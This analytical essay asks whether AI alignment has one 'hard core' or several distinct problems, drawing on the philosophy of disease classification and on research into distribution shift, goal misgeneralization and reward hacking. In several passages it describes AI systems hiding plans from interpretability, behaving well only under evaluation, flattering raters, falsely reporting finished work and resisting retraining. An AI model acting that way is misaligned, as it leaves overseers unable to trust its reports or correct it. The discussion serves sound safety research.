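Suppose three people want to take medicine to a village on an island. One has a van with no fuel, one has a bicycle with a flat tyre, and one is on foot with a sprained ankle. The only bridge to the island has also collapsed. This is a shared obstacle, because none of them can reach the village until someone rebuilds the bridge. But the collapse didn't cause their other problems, and rebuilding the bridge won't fix them.

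No plan works until someone overcomes the hard core, but plenty of work may remain after that. A complete problem is one whose solution would also solve the rest. One problem could be both, but AIXI Labs doesn't claim that its own central question is both. A footnote to the announcement says that once the core problems are solved, the biggest remaining obstacle may be that deep learning relies on methods nobody fully understands.

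Each plan has a list of obstacles that someone must overcome for it to work. In the example, the lists are {bridge, fuel}, {bridge, tyre} and {bridge, ankle}. A hard core can be defined exactly as a single obstacle that appears on every list, which makes it a hitting set with one member.

Whether there is one makes a large difference to the value of having many plans. Suppose each plan faces two obstacles, and researchers have an independent 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle. A single plan then has a 25% chance of working. If ten plans have no obstacles in common, the chance that at least one works is

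1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

If the ten plans share one obstacle and each has another of its own, the chance is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 50%.

Adding more plans of the second kind can never raise the chance above 50%, but more attempts to overcome the shared obstacle could. Soares has this in mind when discussing natural abstractions, a research programme based on the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If it succeeded, people might be able to find a concept inside an AI and aim the AI at it. Soares doubts that it will succeed, but he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated programmes like it.

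### A graveyard of failed proposals

Wyeth admits that a single obstacle would be surprising, given how different the various hopes for alignment seem, but suspects one anyway because "such an expansive graveyard of failed proposals suggests a common culprit".

Repeated failures sometimes have a single cause. For centuries inventors tried to build machines that would run forever, using weights, magnets or water, and they all failed because no machine can create energy. But six restaurants on one street might close for six unrelated reasons, such as bad food, a rent increase or a divorce. Counting the closures wouldn't tell us whether they shared a cause.

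How strongly a series of failed proposals suggests a shared obstacle depends on how often proposals would fail without one. Suppose twenty proposals have all failed. A shared obstacle would have made this certain. Without one, if each proposal independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all twenty failing would be less than one in a million, so their failure would be overwhelming evidence of a shared obstacle. But most new ideas in a difficult field fail. If each proposal had a 90% chance of failing, all twenty would fail about 12% of the time, so their failure would multiply the odds of a shared obstacle by about eight. At 99%, it would barely change the odds.

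The evidence is weaker still if the proposals resemble each other. If the twenty were variations on three ideas, and each idea had a 90% chance of failing, there would be a 73% chance that all twenty failed, even if the ideas failed for unrelated reasons. People who trained together and read the same papers may well produce such variations.

Proposals can also fail together because they share an assumption. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and find that three of the easiest to use are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including deception that emerges early in training. The three are learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the training process that all three depend on. A shared cause of this kind would come from one way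 of building AI, and another way might avoid it.

Dung and Mai's results offer some support for a hard core. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalization from alignment training, which is close to what Soares fears. The exception is Scientist AI, which doesn't pursue goals. But Dung and Mai chose to look for failure conditions that might affect many techniques, and set aside narrower ones, such as whether a debater can persuade a judge of the truth more easily than of a falsehood. So their table can't show how many techniques would also fail for reasons specific to them.

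Nobody has tried most of the proposals on the kind of system they were meant for, so "failed" usually means that a critic found an objection. If one critic uses one theory to judge every proposal, the flaw they seem to share may come from the theory. Soares reviewed a long series of plans, partly through dialogues with imaginary versions of the people behind them, and warned that these dialogues probably misrepresented some of their views.

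Even so, Soares doesn't object to every plan for the same reason. One plan would train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Another would train one system to report what another knows. Soares objects that nothing would keep either plan working through the sharp left turn. A third plan would divide AI into narrow services, none of them dangerous, and Soares's main worry is that someone else would build a general system first. Soares says agreements between companies fail because of politics. So the shared obstacle applies to plans for aligning a highly capable general system, and plans that avoid building one have other problems.

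Something similar happens when Wyeth, who accepts that a hard core must affect every known path to a solution, examines several of those paths. Developers might read a system's internal activity and intervene when it plans something bad. But a misaligned system gains from being hard to read, and if developers discard every version they catch hiding something, they may end up with one that hides better. Developers might instead reward good steps of reasoning. Wyeth doubts that this alone can produce a powerful system, and rewarding results as well would bring back the incentive to cheat. Systems that only predict are a partial exception, but they are less useful. So "all approaches" seems to mean all approaches to building a useful agent.

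Experiments could distinguish the possible explanations better than a longer list of failures. Researchers could build a simulated workplace where a learner can block the messages its trainers use to correct it, and an otherwise identical one where it can't. If ten proposals all fail when the learner can block corrections and work when it can't, interference is the common cause. If some fail in both workplaces, something else is also wrong with them. To find out whether a shared training process causes the failures, researchers would need to test proposals that don't use it. To rule out the influence of a single critic, several reviewers with different views could each write down why each proposal fails before hearing anyone's theory.

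*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) gives another reason to develop unrelated approaches. It argues that the division between researchers who work on behaviour and those who work on internal representations makes models more vulnerable to deceptive misalignment, and it recommends combining methods that detect misalignment in different ways. This would help a great deal if the methods have different weaknesses, but much less if a hard core defeats them all.

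### Ten candidates for the core

If alignment has a single hard core, researchers should be able to say what it is. In 2022, participants in a training programme for alignment researchers tried to agree on one before choosing a project. *The Core of the Alignment Problem is* lists the ten candidates they considered, which are of different kinds (see the last column below).

| Candidate | The hardest part of alignment | What it names |
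|---|---|---|
| Pointers problem | Aiming a system at any chosen thing in the world | A missing ability |
| Distribution shift | Making values carry over to new situations | A cause |
| Corrigibility | Building a system that defers to people | A fix |
| Goodharting | Preventing strong optimisation from spoiling a proxy | A cause |
| Mesa-optimizers | Preventing systems that plan towards a wrong goal | A cause |
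| Ontology identification | Translating between people's concepts and the system's | A missing ability |
| Wireheading | Preventing systems that seek only their own reward signal | A failure |
| Deception | Preventing systems that act aligned until their release | A failure |
| Non-agentic AI | Getting important work from a system that isn't an agent | A fix |
| Sharp left turn | Keeping values intact through a jump to general ability | A cause |

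Many of the candidates are therefore not rivals. Someone could consistently believe that deception is the worst failure, distribution shift its main cause and corrigibility the best fix. The participants also listed assumptions that would support each candidate, but these mix reasons to think a problem is central with reasons to work on it. For distribution shift, one assumption is that building a general AI always creates new situations, partly because the system itself becomes more intelligent, which suggests that the problem is central. Another is that researchers can learn enough about how systems generalize to obtain guarantees. This is only a reason to work on the problem, since people can also make progress on problems that aren't central.

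The participants chose distribution shift. They thought it explained why mesa-optimizers are dangerous and why ontology identification matters, and fitted well with the sharp left turn. But they said this choice should not be readers' main takeaway from the post.

Removing distribution shift would not remove every difficulty on the list, so it fails the intervention test for a shared cause. If a system met only situations exactly like its training, the coin would always be in the usual place and the agent would always reach it. But the boat circled for points in the same game it trained on, and chatbots flatter the same people who rate them. The participants' full description of the core covers such cases by including situations "under extreme optimization pressure" as well as new ones. Joining two conditions with "or" covers more cases, but it doesn't show that those cases have one cause.

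Even the failures that do require a new situation have less in common than the name "distribution shift" suggests. Training the coin agent on more varied levels helped. A system that behaves well only under evaluation also responds to a difference between situations, but more varied tests won't help if it recognises those as tests too. The name is accurate and somewhat informative for both failures, but they still need different fixes, much as flu and athlete's foot are both infections but need different treatments.

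### The case for several problems

Grietzer, writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's effects on human autonomy and flourishing, objects to the idea that there is any such thing as *the* alignment problem. People use the name for at least six:

- preventing AI agents from developing goals of their own and taking over
- making AI systems' reasoning intelligible to people
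- making AI systems good at solving problems as people specify them
- ensuring that AI strengthens people's control over their lives and doesn't erode it
- getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, meaning a measure of how good each outcome is for people
- ensuring that AI has good long-term effects on society as a whole

Putting any of these at the centre requires a theory of how it relates to the other five. Grietzer argues that speaking of a single problem commits people to such a theory before they have stated or defended it. One such theory, which Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model after work at a research centre in Berkeley, reduces the list to learning a human utility function. In this model, an advanced agent either has such a function or wants to take over, so teaching it the function would resolve nearly all the difficulties. Grietzer replies that people are kind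 and helpful to friends without knowing everything their friends want, so complete knowledge of someone's values may not be necessary. Such knowledge is also not enough, because an agent can know what people value without caring about it.

This is a strong objection to assuming a shared solution, but it doesn't rule out a shared obstacle. Wyeth deliberately sets aside regulation, competition and geopolitics. The obstacle in Wyeth's argument could block every way of preventing takeover and every way of teaching values, yet have little to do with AI's long-term effects on society. Grietzer's point still applies to the phrase "the hard core of alignment", because the phrase doesn't specify which of the six problems has the core.

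*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* goes further and concludes that no single ideal can unify the concepts of alignment, because it finds conflicts between them. This doesn't rule out a shared obstacle either, since the same difficulty can block people who are pursuing conflicting goals.

Philosopher Travis LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as a class of problems that arise when people delegate tasks to a machine. The machine may have the wrong objective, people may be unable to see or verify what it does, or it may serve some people at others' expense. This view is closer to the rule of independent fixability, because fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee any improvement in the others. For example, a system could have a perfect objective and let people verify everything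 it does, and still benefit its owner while harming the people it makes decisions about. But the three problems can make each other worse. If a police force predicts crime from biased arrest records, the records are a bad proxy for crime and also hide information, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct them.

Two other works divide alignment on similar grounds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the shared-solution criterion, separating specifying a goal from getting a system to generalize correctly because their technical solutions tend to look very different. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even perfect alignment to a fixed target may leave severe risks to society, though it treats the technical and social problems as connected.

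A more direct challenge came from a reader of Wyeth's post, who thought there were several core problems and cited *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* as a very partial list. That essay considers a mind that learns far beyond what people know. Learning changes the mind, so what people knew about it may no longer be true. It uses concepts that people don't have, much as set theorists discuss objects that mean nothing to an outsider. It may also deal with the same matter in several ways, so that someone who understands one of them doesn't realise there are others. The essay adds that a mind can acquire its own aims without any sign that it has, and that nobody has a good account of what determines those aims.

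These difficulties look separable, because people who learned all the mind's current concepts could still lose track of it once it changed. But they also share a cause, since all of them arise or get worse when a mind learns a great deal that people don't know. The cores on the reader's list are therefore one problem if we group difficulties by cause, but perhaps several if we group them by obstacle, because a plan could overcome one difficulty and fail at the next.

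### What people at AI companies say

Anthropic researchers have made statements that seem to support both sides of the debate over whether alignment has a single hard core. Evan Hubinger told Transformer that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people, and Leike also thinks the real test will come with superhuman models. These statements suggest a single core but don't establish one, because the most important problem may not stop every plan, just as the hardest question on an exam need not stop a student from answering the others.

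*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also recalls a talk from early 2024 in which Hubinger gave three separate reasons why inner alignment might be a big problem, each with its own chance of being catastrophic. Models might become misaligned just from pretraining on a large enough scale (5% to 10%). Reinforcement learning might accidentally select a misaligned character from among those a pretrained model can play (10% to 15%). Rewarding results on long tasks that affect the world might select for misaligned agents (20% to 25%). Better oversight might help with all three causes, so Hubinger can hold both views without contradiction.

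Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects "lots of stuff" to break down once models are far more capable than people. That suggests one change in circumstances and many failures, which people could reasonably count as one problem or several.

### Two arguments at cross purposes

Suppose someone who accepts Wyeth's argument tells a colleague that alignment has a single hard core. The colleague objects that Hubinger has described three different routes to misaligned models, and that different changes to training might block each of them. The first person replies that developers would have to make all those changes by retraining, which a competent system might resist. This sounds to the colleague like a refusal to look at the evidence about causes, while the colleague seems to the first person to be listing causes of misalignment when the trouble is that developers can't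 get to the point of correcting it.

Both could be right, because three separate causes can share one obstacle to dealing with them. The two people actually disagree about whether systems will resist correction before developers have finished correcting them, but neither has discussed this.

In the second case, a research director at an AI company reads *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which describes dependence on proxies as a "unifying structural vulnerability" of current training methods. The director decides to stop paying for secure tests, monitoring and reviews of finished work, and to spend the whole budget on a better proxy. An engineer objects that the company needs all these measures because each catches failures that the others miss. The director thinks the engineer doesn't see what the failures have in common, and gives another example of a proxy causing a failure.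 The engineer already agrees about the cause, so the example doesn't resolve their disagreement.

The same survey supports the engineer's conclusion, since it attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces and recommends acting at every level of the system. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers a rival explanation, tracing flattery, invented facts and strategic deception to a system's mistaken model of the world rather than to errors in feedback or rewards. If that is right, the director's perfect proxy could leave the failures in place. The director and the engineer should discuss how much a better proxy would achieve, how soon, and what would catch the remaining failures in the meantime. They could settle part of this by improving the proxy for one model and seeing which failures disappear.

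### What they would still disagree about

If everyone said which way of counting they meant, many of these disputes would end, but some disagreements would remain. One is whether systems will become capable enough to resist correction before people have made them reliably willing to accept it. Soares and Wyeth expect that they will, while Garriga-Alonso expects developers to have many chances to learn from their failures. Developers could collect some evidence by testing whether each new model accepts corrections that conflict with its task, especially when it has a realistic way to avoid them. If models became less willing to accept such corrections as they became more capable, that would support Wyeth's view. Steady or growing willingness would be weaker evidence for Garriga-Alonso's view, because the models might detect the test.

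People also disagree about whether anything useful can avoid the obstacle. A system without goals may be able to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, but it probably can't run a factory for a year. Someone who thinks prediction will provide most of the benefits of AI can accept all of Wyeth's argument and still see an obvious way around the obstacle. Someone who expects companies to insist on agents will think that relying on prediction won't help in practice, even if it works technically.

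The last disagreement is about what alignment should include. If it means only getting a capable machine to do what one person wants, a single obstacle could block every plan. If it also includes deciding whose wishes count, as LaCroix thinks it must, some of the work would remain even if machines never resisted correction, because someone would still have to decide who may correct them.

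## Is one way of counting correct, or does it depend on the purpose?

Even people who say which way of counting they mean can disagree about which way is right. Philosophers of medicine disagree in a similar way about how to group diseases. Realists think some groupings exist in the world and researchers discover them, while pragmatists think the right grouping depends on what someone wants to do with it.

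### Groupings that people discover

A natural kind is a group whose members share many properties for a reason. Raburn (2024), in *Intrinsic Kinds in Internal Medicine*, explains the idea by contrasting horses, which are a natural kind, with square things. If you learn that an animal is a horse, you can infer how it walks, what it eats and that it can sleep standing up, whereas learning that an object is square lets you infer almost nothing beyond its shape. Raburn argues that each disease is also a natural kind. A doctor who diagnoses asthma can expect wheezing, a cough that gets worse at night and some relief from an inhaler, because inflamed and tightened airways explain all three.

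*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (De Canson, 2026) explains the reason more specifically. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because one mechanism produces them. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells destroy myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Damage to the optic nerve causes loss of vision, and damage in the brain appears as lesions on a scan. Drugs that suppress the immune system help many patients because immune activity drives the disease, and patients tend to become more disabled because they lose more myelin. So one mechanism explains the symptoms, the test results, the response to treatment and the prognosis. De Canson argues that if diseases are natural kinds, they are clusters of this sort, but doesn't try to prove that they are natural kinds.

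When a cluster like this exists, counting by cause, by fix and by signature should give roughly the same total. The patients share a mechanism, many respond to the same drugs, and they have similar symptoms and scan results. This agreement is good evidence that the count reflects something about the patients and not just the doctor's method. The agreement isn't exact because patients with similar symptoms can respond differently to the same drug, for reasons nobody understands.

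An AI difficulty is a cluster only if one mechanism inside the models explains how the failures look, what interpretability tools detect, which retraining helps, and what happens as models become more capable. Nadaf found part of this in one language model, where a small set of internal patterns controlled whether it gave broadly misaligned answers.

The relevant cause is the mechanism at work now, not the event that started it. Smoking may give one person lung cancer and another coronary heart disease, but de Canson counts two diseases because uncontrolled cell division and reduced blood flow to the heart are different mechanisms. Similarly, even if training on human approval led to both flattery and false reports of finished work, a realist like de Canson would count them as one problem only if the same mechanism inside the model produced both.

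Realists don't always agree on the count. Koch's discovery led doctors to treat many forms of tuberculosis as one disease, but Raburn counts tuberculosis of the spine and of the lungs as two, because different properties cluster in each. De Canson allows some variation of this kind. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the myelin and symptoms partly clear up between attacks, while in another neither happens. Doctors who describe the mechanism broadly will count these as one disease, and doctors who describe it in detail will count two. De Canson thinks either can be reasonable, depending on what the doctors are doing. But they can't count multiple sclerosis and heart disease as one disease, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else.

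### Diseases with several contributing causes

One objection to realism is that many useful groupings are not tight clusters. For example, lupus, an autoimmune disease, may start only when several factors combine, and some philosophers doubt that depression has any single cause.

Raburn's reply resembles the one Ross described for Parkinson's disease. Many contributing causes can feed into one process, and this process defines the disease. In lupus, the process may be a feedback loop in which the immune response keeps strengthening itself. It may take several things to start the loop, but once it is running, it explains the symptoms.

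Without some limit on this reply, a realist could unite any list by finding a vague enough process. Diabetes suggests a possible limit. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes both cause thirst and weight loss by raising blood sugar. Raburn still counts them as two diseases, because high blood sugar doesn't explain why type 1 usually appears suddenly in young people while type 2 develops slowly in older ones. The loss of the cells that make insulin explains the first pattern, and resistance to insulin explains the second. A shared process therefore has to explain most of what the cases have in common, not just one symptom.

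Some useful groupings fail even this requirement. "Fever of unknown origin" covers patients who share only a symptom, so de Canson says it is not a disease. That seems right, but a hospital still needs the category to decide which patients require more tests. Realism can explain why some groupings support many predictions, but it isn't a reason for the hospital to stop using the others.

### Groupings that people choose

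Botanists class balsa as a hardwood because of the kind of tree it comes from, although it is softer than pine. A carpenter choosing wood for a table needs a different classification. ISKO, a society that studies the organisation of knowledge, uses carpenters as an example of people who need to classify wood to suit their work.

Erasmus (2026), in *A goal-directed approach to disease classification*, argues that whether to classify a disease by cause, symptoms or mechanism depends on what a doctor or researcher needs to know about it, which in turn depends on their goal. Each choice makes some connections less obvious. *Crossing paths*, a 2026 study of how doctors classify cancer and diabetes, points out that calling breast cancer a disease of the breast draws attention to its connection with other breast diseases but obscures its connection with cancers elsewhere in the body.

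The invented company's four AI difficulties count as one problem by cause, two by signature and three by fix, and each count suits a different purpose. A researcher who wants to explain the failures should count by cause, because an explanation has to identify what would have to change to prevent them. Here that is a single practice, rewarding whatever evaluators approve of. The manager who assigns repair work should count by fix, because each of the three fixes needs its own staff and budget. For a similar practical reason, the CVE Program counts software flaws separately when people can fix them independently. The people who monitor the systems should count by signature, because they have only records of what the systems did and need a way to detect each of the two patterns.

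A forecaster needs to know how the solutions depend on each other, which none of these totals shows. Suppose the company has a safeguard that fails 10 times in 100 and can add one more. A second safeguard that fails on the same 10 occasions wouldn't prevent any more failures, while one that fails 20 times in 100, but independently of the first, would cut the failures to 2 in 100. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others.

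Once the purpose of a count is fixed, the total depends on facts about the company's systems. This answers the objection that counting by purpose lets anyone choose a convenient total. The company could tell a regulator that it has only one problem, and a competitor could say that it has three, but if the regulator wants to know how many fixes the company still has to make, the answer is three. The company could also get this count wrong. If it counted two fixes because it assumed that automatic checks would also stop the flattery, the flattery would continue and show that the count was too low.

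The company might still quote the number of causes and hope the regulator mistakes it for the number of repairs. That would be misleading, which is a reason to state the purpose of a count, but it doesn't show that every purpose requires the same count.

The two views overlap. De Canson allows practical considerations to decide how finely to divide a disease, and a pragmatist who wants to explain failures still has to find out what causes them. People can also be realists about some groupings and not others. Maung (2025), in *The Disunity of Disease*, doubts that disease in general is a real kind, but multiple sclerosis could still be one. Similarly, particular AI difficulties could each have a distinct mechanism even if "alignment" is only a convenient name for the work of preventing them.

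### Three questions to ask about a grouping

Someone who proposes that several alignment difficulties are really one problem can test the proposal by asking three questions:

1. If researchers remove the supposed cause and change nothing else, does every difficulty in the group change?
2. Does a fix that researchers found for one difficulty also work on the others?
3. Does the grouping predict a difficulty that nobody has observed yet?

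If a single mechanism produces the whole group, a realist would expect the answer to all three questions to be yes. A pragmatist can use the same questions to find out what the grouping is useful for. For example, if the answer to the second question is no, the grouping may still help explain failures but is a poor guide to repairing them.

A yes to only one question can mislead, because two problems can share a fix without having the same mechanism. Everyone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, and so do many people with type 2. But people with type 2 often need higher doses, because their bodies resist insulin, and some need only diet and exercise.

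Answering yes to all three questions would not prove that a grouping matches divisions that exist independently of people. Page, in *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints*, compares the problem to finding the key that fits a lock. We can't see inside the keyhole, but we know a key fits when the lock opens. Page suggests that nothing could show in the same way that we have divided the world correctly. Successful predictions are not enough, because scientists have had successful theories about things that turned out not to exist, such as phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. The lack of proof matters less to a developer, who mainly needs to know whether a fix will work.

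### Does removing distribution shift change every difficulty?

The 2022 training programme chose distribution shift, a change between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later, as the core of alignment. Not every difficulty depends on such a shift, but it is more plausible that those that do are one problem. They would include the agent that ran past the coin, systems that behave well only under evaluation, and systems with hidden triggers. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds auto-induced distribution shift, in which a system's own behaviour changes the situations it meets. For example, a video site's recommendations might change what its viewers like.

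The coin agent's failure depends on distribution shift. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly calls distribution shift the "underlying mechanism" of goal misgeneralization. However, the definition partly guarantees that all goal misgeneralization failures share this dependence, since a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if it depends on a shift.

A more informative question is whether removing the shift makes a system behave well. Removing it may not be enough for systems that behave well only under evaluation. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut much less often when a sentence identified the run as part of a benchmark. Leaving that sentence out of every test would make the tests more accurate by removing the difference between them and ordinary use, but it presumably wouldn't improve the model, which would take the shortcut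 as often in tests as it does elsewhere.

The question is hard to answer for auto-induced shift. The video site's recommendations change viewers' tastes, so its developers can't easily stop that change without altering the recommendations.

### Does a fix for one kind of shift work on another?

This question has more evidence than the other two, and most of it is discouraging. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested methods for making image recognition more reliable. Some consistently helped when image texture changed, but not when the images came from different places. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods. Some methods helped in many cases, but the best one varied with the dataset and the type of shift.

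Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, found much the same for systems that learn from reward, including simulated robots. They tested 17 methods under 273 different disturbances, such as noisy sensors, altered physics and delayed actions. Methods designed to cope with shifts did better than standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict which kinds it handled well.

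One reason is that "distribution shift" covers several mathematically different changes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides shifts into three main types. In selection bias, the training examples don't represent what the system will encounter, as when it learns from photographs and then has to recognise objects in paintings. In spurious correlation, two things go together in training but not afterwards, like the coin and the end of the level. In label shift, some correct answers become more or less common than they were in training.

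A standard remedy for one form of selection bias is to give each training example a weight:

weight = how common such examples are in use ÷ how common they are in training.

Suppose 10% of a driving system's training pictures show night and 90% show day, but the system will drive equally often in both. Giving each night picture a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 and each day picture a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, makes night and day count equally in training. This doesn't work if no training pictures show night, because there are no night pictures to weight. It also doesn't work for the coin agent if the coin was at the end of every training level, because there are no levels with the coin elsewhere to weight.

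Fixes can carry over when two problems have the same mathematical structure. Liu and colleagues show that selection bias closely corresponds to data pruning, which means training on a chosen small part of a large dataset. In both, a system has to learn from one set of examples and do well on another, so researchers can adapt methods for either problem to the other. People usually prune data to save computing power, and few would list it as an alignment difficulty. The shared structure was a better guide to which fixes would transfer than the name "distribution shift" was.

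These studies mostly measure how well systems perform, not whether they pursue the wrong goal. They leave open whether a fix for the coin agent would help with a model that behaves well only under evaluation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) investigates a fix that could in principle apply to both. It treats distribution shift as often inevitable and has an agent ask an expert for help when its situation is unfamiliar. This might help the coin agent, which has no information showing that the coin matters more than the end of the level. A model that behaves worse outside tests has a different fault, because it may detect that its situation has changed and still not ask for help.

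### Does the grouping predict anything new?

Thinking about distribution shift has suggested new failures to look for. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) described two in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* and built small language models that exhibit them.

Their simplest model answered multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. They first trained it to answer as one of two characters, about equally often. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. If Alice gives a share *w* of the answers, the average reward is

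*w* × (Alice's reward) + (1 − *w*) × (Bob's reward).

Bob earns nothing on A questions, so training pushes *w* towards 1. The model ended up answering almost always as Alice. Although the A and B questions differed only in their label, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

The two new failures work the same way but involve more characters. In one, training on any three of six types of task made the model refuse the other three. In the other, training on tasks dated 2025 improved the model's work on those but not on tasks dated 2026 or 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks still didn't help with 2027, so a developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would never improve its work on the next year's.

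These results show that such failures are possible, but they don't confirm a prediction, because Barzdukas and colleagues designed the models to fail this way. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary training produces the same failures.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made predictions that could have turned out wrong. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, sometimes with one goal and sometimes with a second goal after the first. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents chose fairly consistently. They usually followed shape more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training still affected their choices after the second. A simple model predicted an agent's preferences well from its training history alone, even for kinds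 of training not used to fit the model.

This is good evidence for a narrower grouping, goals that persist from earlier training. It is weaker evidence for distribution shift as a whole, because nobody could have predicted which object an agent would choose from knowing only that the mazes had changed. The predictions were made for toy mazes, and nobody knows whether similar predictions would hold for a language model trained in many stages. Researchers could find out by writing down, before testing a new model, which early goals they expect to survive and in which unfamiliar situations those goals should reappear.
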